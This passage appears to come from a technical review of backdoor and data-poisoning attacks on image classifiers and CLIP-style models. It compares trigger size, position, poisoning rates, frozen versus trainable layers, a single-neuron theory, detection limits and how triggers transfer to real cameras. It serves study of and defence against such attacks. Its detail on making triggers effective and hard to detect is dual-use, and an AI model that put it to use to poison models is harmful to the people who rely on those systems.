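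Wenger and colleagues tested the most central triggers on sets of ten classes, with a poisoning rate of 20%. They started from a ResNet50 trained on the full ImageNet and retrained its last few layers. The table gives averages for triggers chosen by betweenness.

| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Backdoor, overlapping classes removed | 72% | 68% |
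| Open Images | Backdoor, overlapping classes kept | 58% | 63% |
| ImageNet | No backdoor | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, overlapping classes removed | 70% | 58% |
| ImageNet | Backdoor, overlapping classes kept | 59% | 71% |

The backdoors clearly work, but not very reliably. Clean accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet, compared with 0.4 points for the toy robot, yet Wenger and colleagues call the loss small. Removing overlapping classes improved clean accuracy on both datasets. On ImageNet it may have weakened the trigger, but the success rates varied too much between runs to be sure.

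Jeans are a hard test because their appearance varies so much in ordinary photographs, where they can fill half the picture or show as a strip of blue at the edge. The smiley stickers in Wenger and colleagues' earlier experiment all looked alike, and the group reports 89% clean accuracy and 84% attack success for them at the same poisoning rate.

The method has also not reached the scale of the full ImageNet dataset. In the largest test, the researchers added ten unpoisoned classes to the ten poisoned with jeans. On the ImageNet version, clean accuracy was 64% and the attack success rate was 58%, both lower than with the ten poisoned classes alone. They think better training settings would help. The full dataset would also make the attack harder, because any picture of jeans that kept its correct label would teach the network not to treat jeans as the trigger.

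### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

If ordinary objects can serve as triggers, someone inspecting a dataset needs a way to tell planted associations from honest ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is impossible without making assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is a feature in the same sense.
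2. A planted trigger can look natural. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures.
3. A natural feature can act as a trigger without any poisoning, as the tennis ball does.
4. Statistical methods for finding planted data rely on knowing how honest data are distributed, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

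A method that uses only the data therefore has no general basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls. So every defence must rely on an assumption about the clean data, the trigger or the trigger's effect, and will fail when that assumption is false.

The second and third premises rest on examples, which show that no method can work in every case, but not that most triggers are hard to recognise. The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because people know a great deal about natural images even though nobody can write down a formula for them. A person who sees a goose labelled "hen" knows that the label is wrong. The argument is therefore strongest for clean-label attacks, such as the hats, and much weaker for attacks that depend on wrong labels, provided someone checks the labels.

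### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they use the margin, which is the network's score for a picture's given label minus its highest score for any other label. For a given feature, let *g*(*k*) be the average margin on pictures with the feature when the network has trained on exactly *k* other pictures that have it. The strength is the gain from one more:

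*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of training images, *p*, when *k* is a chosen fraction of *p*, such as half.

They justify this by what a backdoor must do. A network trained without poisoned pictures should rarely give the target label to pictures with the trigger, so *g*(0) is low. If the attack works, *g*(*p*) is high. Suppose the margin rises from −8 to 6 over 500 poisoned pictures. The average gain is 14/500, or 0.028 per picture, so the strength must be at least 0.028 at some point in that range.

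But this doesn't guarantee a high strength at the chosen point, as one of their experiments shows. They ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each, every one on a random half of the data. They then scored each picture by how strongly the poisoned pictures affected its margin. In seven of the attacks, a random poisoned picture scored higher than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with a poisoning rate of 5%, the figure was 61%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Half the poisoned pictures were enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99%.

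These scores support the assumption only indirectly, because they show that the trigger affects poisoned pictures more than clean ones but don't rank it against other features. When Khaddaj and colleagues searched for the strongest group of pictures without using information about which were poisoned, the corresponding figures were between 74% and 96%. The search was approximate, which may account for some of the gap.

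The network may learn a single pixel too quickly for it to fit the assumption, even though hardly any clean picture has exactly that colour at that position and the "hen" backdoor rarely failed. Suppose an attacker poisons 1,300 pictures and the network needs only 200 of them. At the halfway point of 650, another poisoned picture makes no difference, so the pixel's strength is zero. The network may still be getting better at recognising a dog breed with each new picture at that point, if the breed also has 1,300 pictures, so the breed would count as the stronger feature. Training on smaller samples might solve this, but the owner doesn't know in advance how small they should be. The measure would miss the actual "hen" pixel in any case, because the stored dataset contained no triggered pictures.

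The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature holds less well when the trigger is a common object. Suppose 1,000 training pictures contain jeans and an attacker relabels 200 of them. A feature depends only on the picture, not on its label, so "contains jeans" covers all 1,000. If adding one more picture with jeans to the training set raises the margin by 0.05 on the 200 relabelled pictures and doesn't change it on the other 800, the average gain is only 0.01. Many legitimate features could be stronger than that.

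Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the trigger first. This makes sense for ranking ways to manipulate a network. But an owner cleaning a dataset has reason to treat the trigger and the other feature differently, because the relabelled pictures of jeans teach the network something false, while the pictures of a rare dog breed are the only way it can learn to recognise that breed.

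## What makes a trigger easy to learn

A trigger's area alone evidently doesn't determine whether a network learns it. Changing one pixel made an ImageNet network classify images as "hen" 99% of the time, yet much larger triggers have often failed in other experiments. In a 2023 comparison, Abad and colleagues used square triggers that were 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, and the two smaller sizes often had almost no effect. Even the smallest square covers about 80 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

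### Squares that often failed

Abad and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and adapted them to MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Each trigger was a black, white or green square in one of the four corners or the middle of the image. The poisoning rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, and the researchers trained five models for every combination.

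The paper reports 11,120 backdoored models, including those from two other kinds of attack. That total seems to include runs with green squares on the greyscale digits, which the researchers say they didn't test. Without them, the total would be 9,920.

The researchers conclude that trigger size matters more than poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair, because widening the trigger from 4% to 8% of the image width quadruples its area, and raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 1%, widening a black corner square from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. Enlarging a square in another corner raised the success rate on GoogLeNet from about 10% to more than 80%. Once the square was large, the poisoning rate made little difference.

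This holds only for opaque squares. The two other attacks changed the whole image, one by warping it slightly and the other by adding a faint pattern that differed from image to image. At a poisoning rate of 2%, their best success rates were 59% and 90%, compared with 99% for a square. At 0.5%, they reached at most 12% and 50%.

The best position depended on the dataset. On the digits and CIFAR-10, squares narrower than 8% did worse in the middle than in the corners, and most networks gave the target class only about 10% of the time. On TinyImageNet, only the middle worked well. Corner squares had success rates near zero in most cases, and even a large green one reached only 40%. Abad and colleagues point out that objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre, which might explain why a square in the middle does no harm, but not why squares in the corners fail.

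Colour mattered mostly through contrast, and no single colour or position worked best everywhere. Black squares failed in the corners of the digit images, which are already black. On CIFAR-10, small white squares worked better than small black ones on GoogLeNet (almost 90% against 10% in one comparison). Green worked best in the middle of TinyImageNet pictures.

The backdoors usually reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was on TinyImageNet, where ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.9% at the highest poisoning rate.

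### What a frozen network can learn

The most important difference from the "hen" experiment is probably that Abad and colleagues froze most of each network. In three of the four designs, they retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the filters' outputs. The filters kept their weights from ImageNet training.

If a small square in the corner barely changes the features that reach the last layer, retraining only that layer can't separate triggered pictures from clean ones, however many poisoned examples the attacker adds. The earring trigger in Wenger and colleagues' study probably failed for the same reason. By contrast, training could change every layer of the "hen" network.

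When Abad and colleagues trained only AlexNet's last layer, the backdoor's success rate was nearly 0%. They then unfroze the network step by step on the digits and CIFAR-10, and the backdoor started to work once they were retraining all three fully connected layers, which follow the convolutions. But most of the square triggers still failed on AlexNet, so freezing wasn't the only obstacle. The researchers suspect dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but say they aren't sure.

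Unfreezing layers can also lower clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the researchers had to retrain some of AlexNet's convolutional layers as well. Clean accuracy was then about 22%, compared with 46% when those layers stayed fixed, so a victim would have no reason to train a network that way.

Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network trains from scratch, but their AlexNet test supports only the narrower claim that having more trainable layers helps. Pang and colleagues did compare training from scratch with retraining a clean network, mainly on CIFAR-10, and found only small differences. BadNets had a success rate of 76.9% from scratch and 72.4% with retraining, while TrojanNN had 98.9% and 91.5%. So a network that has already learned its task can still learn a trigger fairly well, provided its layers can change.

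Training more layers doesn't always help. In Dao and colleagues' animal experiments, mislabelled photographs of a tennis ball worked better when only the last layer was trained than when the whole network was. "Tennis ball" is an ImageNet class, so the network's features presumably responded to the ball already. Freezing layers is mainly a problem for triggers that those features don't respond to, such as a small square in a corner.

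Freezing may also explain a disagreement about which networks are most vulnerable. Abad and colleagues usually found VGG the easiest to backdoor and attributed this to its large number of neurons, whereas Pang and colleagues found it the hardest of their three designs. But most of VGG's neurons couldn't change in the frozen networks, so their number is a doubtful explanation. The reason may instead be that VGG passes its final grid of features to the next layer position by position, while ResNet averages over the grid first. This could make a response in one corner easier for a frozen VGG to use, though neither group tested it.

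### How often training shows the trigger

The two experiments also differed in how often the network was trained on triggered pictures. The "hen" attack could add triggered copies to every batch during backdoor training. Abad and colleagues mixed a small share of poisoned pictures into the dataset, where they were distributed at random across batches.

The TinyImageNet experiments used batches of 32 images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the chance that a batch contains no triggered image is 0.995³², or about 85%. At 2%, it is still 52%. Most updates at the lowest rate therefore improved only the main task.

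Pang and colleagues compared three ways to combine clean and triggered pictures, each with a mixing coefficient of 0.01. The first mixed the pictures across the whole dataset, the second added triggered pictures to every batch, and the third computed separate losses for clean and triggered pictures and gave the triggered loss a weight of 0.01.

| Attack method | Mixed across the dataset | Added to every batch | Combined in the loss |
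|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 59.3% | 72.4% | 21.6% |
| TrojanNN | 72.2% | 91.5% | 22.9% |
| Reflection Backdoor | 46.2% | 79.2% | 18.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 99.6% | 100.0% | 33.6% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization | 92.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

Adding triggered pictures to every batch gave the highest success rate for every attack, beating dataset mixing by 13 to 33 percentage points for the first three. Pang and colleagues say this is because every batch has the same number of triggered pictures and each one appears alongside its clean original, so the trigger is the only difference that can explain the change of label.

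The poor results in the last column may not apply to the "hen" attack, which also combined two losses but could give the backdoor a much larger weight. Pang and colleagues attribute these results to the weight of 0.01, which makes each step towards the backdoor very small. That can't be the full explanation, since triggered pictures that make up 1% of a dataset also contribute about 1% of the total loss.

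Too few triggered pictures is a less convincing explanation for why squares in the corners of TinyImageNet pictures failed. The dataset has 500 training pictures per class, so a 2% poisoning rate adds about 2,000 triggered pictures to the target class, four times its original number. That was enough when the square was in the middle. The corner squares more likely failed because the frozen features barely responded to them.

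The number of classes seems to matter less. When Pang and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, BadNets' success rate fell from 72.4% to 64.5% and TrojanNN's fell from 91.5% to 89.8%.

### Measuring how fast a network learns a backdoor

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, proposed a way to measure how readily a classifier picks up a trigger. They trained it to minimise

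L(clean pictures) + β L(triggered pictures) + λ Ω(*w*)

β sets how much the triggered training pictures count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The last term, regularisation, penalises large weights to keep the classifier simple, and λ sets its strength. A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test pictures falls as β rises. If the loss drops steeply near β = 0, the classifier learns the backdoor even when the triggered training pictures have little influence.

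The backdoor learning curves became steeper when the attacker poisoned more pictures, when the trigger was larger or more visible, and when the classifier was more complex. Cinà and colleagues first studied simple classifiers on pairs of classes, such as "tench" and "truck" from ImageNet. With strong regularisation, some of these classifiers kept a high accuracy on clean pictures while the backdoor mostly failed. The linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and regularisation kept those weights small.

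Two ResNets were also fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The trigger was a patterned change across the picture, and the networks had to label each triggered picture as the class that follows its true class on the list. This is harder than labelling every triggered picture "hen", because the network still has to recognise the original class.

| Network | Poisoning rate | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
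|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 10 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 50 | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every comparison, especially at the lower poisoning rate. Longer training also helped, which Cinà and colleagues treat as a form of complexity because a network that trains longer can fit more detail. But with five times as many passes, the network also trains on every triggered picture five times as often, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

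The proposed measure works less well for these networks than for simple classifiers. It rescales the slope of the curve at β = 0 to between −1 and 1, where higher values mean faster learning. All eight networks score between 0.9955 and 0.9992 when the researchers estimate the slope with β = 0.01. The ResNet18 with a 52.6% success rate scores 0.9986, while the one with 88.0% scores 0.9955, so the measure ranks these two in the wrong order. It describes how quickly the loss starts to fall rather than how far it eventually falls.

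The networks respond to even a very small dose. Without the rescaling, the scores correspond to a drop in loss of roughly 1.4 to 8 when β rises from 0 to 0.01.

A network could in principle lower that loss by memorising each poisoned picture as an exception. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found evidence against this on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They added random noise to a picture 250 times and recorded how often the network chose each class. If *p*ₖ is the share of noisy copies that go to class *k*, their measure is

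*W* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

*W* is zero if every copy gets the same label and 0.69 if two labels get half each. It was lower for pictures with a working trigger than for clean ones, and lowest for the most successful triggers. The networks had learned a stable rule that the trigger decides the label, rather than memorised exceptions, which should be fragile and have a high *W*. Some adversarial patterns also lowered *W*, so a low *W* isn't specific to backdoors.

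### A theory with a single neuron

The experiments show that feature learning, or training that changes a model's internal features, helps the model learn small triggers, but they don't show how much. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik calculate the size of this effect for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In this model, the pictures of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The attacker takes a fraction *p* of the first class, adds α*v* to each picture and relabels it as the second class. The trigger pattern *v* has length 1, and α sets its strength. Because *p* is a fraction of one class, the poisoning rate for the whole dataset is *p*/2.

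The classifier is a single neuron,

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + (*b*/2)(*u* · *x*)² + *c*

which chooses the first class if *f* is positive and the second if it is negative. Training minimises the average squared difference between *f* and the correct label, +1 or −1. The term *w* · *x* adds up evidence value by value. The other term measures how far the picture extends along a direction *u*, the neuron's feature, and squares the result.

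Without feature learning, *b* is zero and the classifier is linear. Training then gives the trigger's direction a weight proportional to *p*α. When the trigger appears in a new picture, that weight multiplies a change of size α, so the total effect on *f* is proportional to *p*α². To keep the effect constant as *p* falls, the attacker needs

α ∝ *p*^(−1/2)

With feature learning, *u* turns towards the trigger and training makes *b* proportional to *p*α². Squaring the feature contributes another α², for a total effect proportional to *p*α⁴. The required strength is then

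α ∝ *p*^(−1/4)

If an attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear case, but only 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate *p*, so it is negligible when *p* is small.

The feature doesn't have to match the trigger perfectly. Seddik and Seddik calculate that the squared term dominates once the overlap between the two exceeds about *p*^(1/4) of its maximum, or 10% when *p* is 0.0001. In one setting where they trained *u* along with everything else, the overlap was between 64% and 95%. A frozen feature pointing in a random direction among 150,528 pixel values would typically overlap by about 0.3%, far too little to help. Pretrained filters aren't random, but this calculation illustrates how a frozen network can miss a trigger that a trainable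 one would learn easily.

Seddik and Seddik connect their result to a finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the training set. The theory only partly explains this finding, because if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, *p* falls by the same factor and the trigger still has to become 3.2 times as strong.

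The fraction of training data that is poisoned, *p*, can be extremely small. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some models, including networks that, like ResNet18, set negative values to zero. This should leave normal performance almost intact, since the poisoned example is only one among many.

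### Which directions are cheap

The required strength also depends on the trigger's direction. In both cases α is proportional to 1/*T*, where

*T*² = *v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*

The formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so *T* is small in directions where ordinary pictures vary a lot. Suppose pictures vary independently in two directions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 1 in the second. *T* is then 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so a trigger in the first has to be ten times as strong as one in the second.

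In their discussion, Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is easier to learn in a direction of large variance, which contradicts their own formula. The formula makes more sense, because a trigger would be harder to detect where clean pictures vary widely than where they barely differ.

The mistake affects how to interpret their experiments. To simulate a stealthy attacker, they placed the trigger in the direction where the pictures vary most, which is where the trigger must be strongest according to the formula. The same handicap applied to both types of learning, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between the two powers of *p*.

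The experiments agree with those powers, but they measured the required trigger strength on artificial data. Seddik and Seddik took pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, estimated the means and covariances of the images, and trained on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. The lowest value of *p* was 1%. They also report that a neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change.

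In their CIFAR-10 results, at *p* = 1% and a trigger strength of 3, the success rate was 97% with feature learning and 28% without it. Clean accuracy was 72% with feature learning and 66% without it, although the theory predicts no difference. The two classifiers therefore differed in more than their response to the trigger.

### A single pixel in the theory

For a trigger that changes only one pixel value, *T*² is the inverse of the variance that remains in that value once all the others are known. The product α*T* is therefore the size of the change divided by the typical error in predicting the value from the rest of the picture.

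Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the error in predicting one from the others is often small. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, a trigger that raises a pixel's value by 200 levels has a strength of 200/5 = 40 standard deviations.

The thresholds depend on *S*, which measures how far apart the two classes are. With *S* = 1.5, the clean accuracy is about 93%. Writing Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the approximate attack success rate at small *p* is

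Φ(−*S* + ((1 + 2*S*²)/*S*) × *q*)

where *q* rises from 0 to 1 as the trigger gets stronger. Without feature learning, *q* = *e*/(*e* + 2) with *e* = *p*(α*T*)². With it, *q* = *r*/(*r* + 4) with *r* = *p*(α*T*)⁴. The table uses *p* = 0.0001.

| Strength in standard deviations | Success without feature learning | Success with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 22% |
| 14 | 7% | 63% |
| 40 | 11% | 98% |
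| 141 | 63% | 98% |

A neuron with feature learning reaches a success rate of 63% at about 14 standard deviations, whereas a linear neuron needs about 141. The pixel lies between these thresholds, so it would almost always work on the neuron with feature learning and almost never on the linear one. The linear neuron gives the target class 7% of the time even without poisoning.

This illustration uses a model with one neuron and two classes, so it is not a result about ImageNet. It also assumes a typical error of 5 levels. If the typical error were 20 levels, as it might be for grass or fur, the same pixel would have a strength of 10 and succeed only 22% of the time.

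A single-pixel trigger is also harder to learn than a bell-curve model of natural variation suggests. Under that model, a natural deviation of 40 standard deviations essentially never happens, but real photographs contain stars, reflections and sharp edges, which a network has to distinguish from the trigger.

The neuron squares its feature, so its output doesn't depend on the direction of the change. A pixel 200 levels too dark would activate the backdoor about as well as one 200 levels too bright. A larger network can learn to distinguish them, but only if doing so reduces the training loss.

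The formula may also explain why a trigger's area is a poor guide to how easily it is learned. Brightening a whole square resembles changes that are common in photographs, such as a pale wall or a patch of sky, while brightening an isolated pixel resembles few of them. Each pixel added to a square is also partly predictable from its neighbours. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that nine scattered pixels worked better than a block for most attacks, though their test didn't measure *T*.

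### Transformers and models that match pictures with text

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, but vision transformers can learn very small triggers too. Deng and Zhou trained vision transformers with just one pass through the poisoned training set. Their single-pixel trigger still usually worked at the lower poisoning rate, 0.2%, which would be about 2,600 pictures in the full ImageNet training set. That number may not apply to a fixed pixel, since they adapted their pixel to each picture.

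A trigger's position still matters in transformers. *PASTA* (2026) reports that a trigger the size of one transformer patch works in more positions if the training images show it in several. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that many defences that work well on convolutional networks are much less effective on transformers.

Backdooring a model that matches pictures with text seems to require a lower poisoning rate. The best known of these models is CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, mostly collected from the web, and can classify a picture by finding which of several descriptions fits it best. An attacker poisons it by adding a trigger to some training pictures and giving them captions that mention the target.

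*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.01% of the training data is enough for an almost perfect attack success rate. That is 300 pictures in CC3M, a common research dataset of 3 million image-text pairs, and 40,000 in the original CLIP training set of 400 million pairs (sizes from *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, 2025). If the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share, as it seems to in language models, far fewer than 40,000 might be enough for the original CLIP.

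Some experiments may use more poisoned pictures than they need. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes backdooring two CLIP models that use vision transformers, with 1,500 poisoned pictures among 500,000 image-caption pairs, or 0.3%. The target captions contained the word "banana", and the researchers tested the models on ImageNet's validation pictures. They were studying how to remove backdoors and didn't look for the smallest number of poisoned pictures that would work.

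CLIP may be easy to poison because its training captions vary so much. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 pictures with the same label, so 300 poisoned ones have to outweigh a strong pattern. In a web dataset, few captions are repeated hundreds of times, so 300 pictures that share both a trigger and a target word would stand out. If so, ordinary repetition on the web could create a backdoor without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, and a popular model from the open-source project OpenCLIP had already learned it.

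## Why triggers trained digitally can work in real scenes

Attackers usually train backdoors on edited pictures, because software can paste a trigger into thousands of them in minutes. When a camera photographs a real object, the lens, sensor and software each change the image that the network receives. The backdoor works in a real scene only if the features it relies on remain after these changes.

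### From the scene to the network

Suppose a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shows a black wall with a white dot just large enough to fill one pixel, and beside the dot, a green mug that spans 100 pixels.

| Step | White dot | Green mug |
|---|---|---|
| Camera twice as far away | Its pixel gets a quarter of the light | 50 pixels wide |
| Camera 60 degrees to one side | Looks half as wide, so half the light | Same colour, handle in a different place |
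| Dimmer lighting | Less contrast with the wall | Darker green |
| Slight lens blur | Its pixel keeps about 15% of the light | Softer edges |
| Sensor noise | Visible unless the noise is heavy | Grainy but still green |
| Heavy compression | A faint smudge | Less texture, same colour and outline |
| Cropping | New position, or gone | New position, or partly cut off |
| Shrinking to the network's input size | Nearly averaged away | About 22 pixels wide |

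The blur figure assumes a bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. Compression affects the dot and the mug differently. JPEG, the most common photo format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the weight of each pattern. An evenly green block needs only the coarsest pattern, but a single bright pixel needs nearly all 64 in similar amounts, and heavy compression rounds the weights of most of the finer ones to zero.

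An attacker who edits the photo file bypasses every step up to and including sensor noise. The compromised loss code in the "hen" experiment bypassed the whole sequence.

### One white pixel in a 1,000-pixel photograph

Suppose a square photograph measures 1,000 pixels on each side and is black except for one white pixel. Software reduces it to 224 by 224. Each new pixel covers 1,000/224 = 4.46 old pixels in each direction, or about 20 in total. If the software averages them, the new pixel's value is

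255 × (224/1,000)² = 12.8

After normalisation, the red value rises by 0.22 units, compared with 4.37 for a pixel that turns fully white in the network's input. If the white pixel lies where four pixels of the resized image meet, each of the four brightens by only about 3 levels.

When shrinking an image, some software copies one old pixel for each new one instead of averaging several, so the white pixel has a 5% chance of surviving at full strength and otherwise disappears.

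The reduction also weakens noise. Averaging 20 pixels lowers random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to about 2.2, so a mark of 12.8 levels would still stand out on a plain background. A network could probably learn such a faint mark if its training pictures contained it, but one trained on a fully white pixel has learned to respond to a signal 20 times as strong.

Shrinking a photo to the network's input size alters a green mug much less than a single-pixel trigger. Averaging 20 equally green pixels gives the same green, so the mug's interior doesn't change colour, and the mug still covers several hundred pixels of the input.

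A physical version of the single-pixel trigger would be very hard to aim. With a typical phone camera, one pixel of the network's input covers a patch about 7 millimetres wide on a wall 2 metres away and 37 millimetres wide on a wall 10 metres away. A white sticker that fills the pixel at 2 metres fills about 4% of it at 10 metres. If the backdoor responds only to one position, the attacker also has to line the sticker up with that one pixel out of 50,176.

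### When the trigger moves or changes

Even a larger trigger can stop working when it appears in a slightly different place. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 25%, using a 3 by 3 square of black and grey pixels in one corner as the trigger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with the square in its original place, but less than 50% of the time when they moved it by two or three pixels. Scaled to a 224-pixel image, that shift would be 14 to 21 pixels.

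Making the grey pixels darker also sharply reduced the trigger's success, but making them brighter had no effect. The network seems to have learned to respond to a minimum contrast rather than an exact colour.

They then took test pictures that contained a similar black-and-white square and either mirrored the whole picture or shrank it by a few pixels and put it at a random position on a black background. They also trained a second set of networks on poisoned pictures that they had randomly mirrored, shrunk and shifted.

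| Test picture | VGG-19, fixed trigger | VGG-19, varied trigger | ResNet-34, fixed trigger | ResNet-34, varied trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirrored | 1.1% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels | 22.7% | 100% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels | 1.6% | 100% | 1.5% | 100% |

Varied training removed the weakness entirely in these tests. The networks might have learned to treat the black borders as the trigger, so Li and colleagues applied the same random changes to the clean training pictures, which made the borders useless as a clue. However, they shrank the training pictures by at most four pixels, and attack success dropped steeply when the test pictures shrank by more than that.

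Noise and colour changes affected the attacks much less. With noise of 20 levels, the ResNet-34's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 36.4%, but the square still worked 100% of the time. All three attacks tested kept success rates above 92% under changes of up to 40% in contrast, brightness or saturation, and under hue shifts of a similar setting.

The brightness result is consistent with the effect of darkening the grey pixels. The brightness test made the whole picture darker or lighter, so the square kept most of its contrast with its surroundings, while the other test changed only the trigger.

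Li and colleagues also printed a few triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The network with varied training labelled all the photographs shown in the paper as the target class, "deer", while the network with a fixed trigger labelled them correctly. This is only a demonstration, because there are too few photographs to estimate a success rate. All the training used pictures 32 pixels wide. Li and colleagues repeated the main results in a shorter paper in 2021.

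### Pasted sunglasses and real ones

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, a face recognition study, offers better evidence that pasted objects can substitute for real ones. Its main experiments used real photographs for training, and most of the worn objects triggered the backdoor over 90% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers photographed sunglasses and a bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto clean pictures of the volunteers. They trained networks on these edited pictures at poisoning rates of up to 40% and averaged the results over five target people.

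Both objects activated the backdoor when volunteers wore them, and the success rates closely followed those for digitally pasted objects. An attacker would therefore not need photographs of anyone wearing the trigger.

They mirrored both the clean and the poisoned training pictures, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height, so their training already included the kind of variation that Li and colleagues recommend. The trigger's position on the face also varies little, because sunglasses sit over the eyes.

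The researchers tested camera faults separately by degrading the test images without changing the trained networks. They applied blur with a window of up to 40 pixels, JPEG compression from light to heavy, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 60 levels. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept high attack success rates even under some faults that visibly reduced accuracy on clean faces. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success and clean accuracy fell together.

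Pasted sunglasses worked much less well as triggers in later experiments by Dao and colleagues, especially when they trained every layer of the network. One reason may be that they poisoned far less of the training set than the Chicago researchers did at their highest rates. Another may be that the Chicago researchers trained only the last two layers.

Keeping the early layers fixed could make a digitally trained trigger much more likely to work in real scenes. The early layers of a face recognition network have learned from real photographs, so they probably respond to pasted and real sunglasses in similar ways. If the whole network can change, it may instead learn details that only the pasted version has, such as a hard cut edge or lighting that doesn't match the face. This would explain why Dao and colleagues' pasted sunglasses did much better with a frozen network.

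### Could rectangles replace a toy?

These results make it more plausible that green and yellow rectangles could train a backdoor for a toy robot, as in the zoo test. Resizing removes many of the differences between the rectangles and the toy. In a 12-megapixel photograph, any detail less than about 12 pixels across shrinks to less than one pixel of the network's input. A toy 350 pixels wide becomes a shape 30 pixels wide, with areas of green and yellow but little visible texture. Blur and compression remove more of the real toy's detail.

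The sunglasses results support this only partly, because the Chicago researchers pasted in photographs of the actual trigger. These showed its real outline and shading, so the networks could learn more than its colours. Rectangles have straight sides and square corners that the toy lacks. A network that relied on those corners would have missed the toy, and it could have learned to rely on them because the whole network was trainable during fine-tuning.

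Training programs normally crop and mirror pictures before passing them to the loss function, so these changes don't move a trigger that the loss code adds afterwards. Any variation in the rectangles' size or position has to come from the attacker's own code.

The rectangles probably worked because a photograph preserves a rough arrangement of colours. Photographs of the same toy in grey would help test this.

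### A trigger that the camera erased

Triggers with high success rates on edited pictures often fail once a camera is involved. *Invisible Poison*, which Ning, Li and colleagues presented at INFOCOM in 2021, describes a clean-label attack with reported success rates of over 97% digitally and over 80% through a printer and camera. These two figures come from different triggers, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much success a single trigger loses in transfer.

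The attack hides a noise-like pattern in correctly labelled pictures. On ten ImageNet classes with 500 training pictures each, poisoning 50 pictures made the attack succeed 97.2% of the time when software added the pattern to the test picture. When the researchers displayed triggered pictures on a monitor and photographed the screen, the success rate fell below 9% at every poisoning rate they tried, even with 500 poisoned pictures.

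A second pattern was computed to have a similar effect on a network while surviving cropping and compression. In printed pictures, a patch of this pattern covering 1% of the area succeeded 80.2% of the time.

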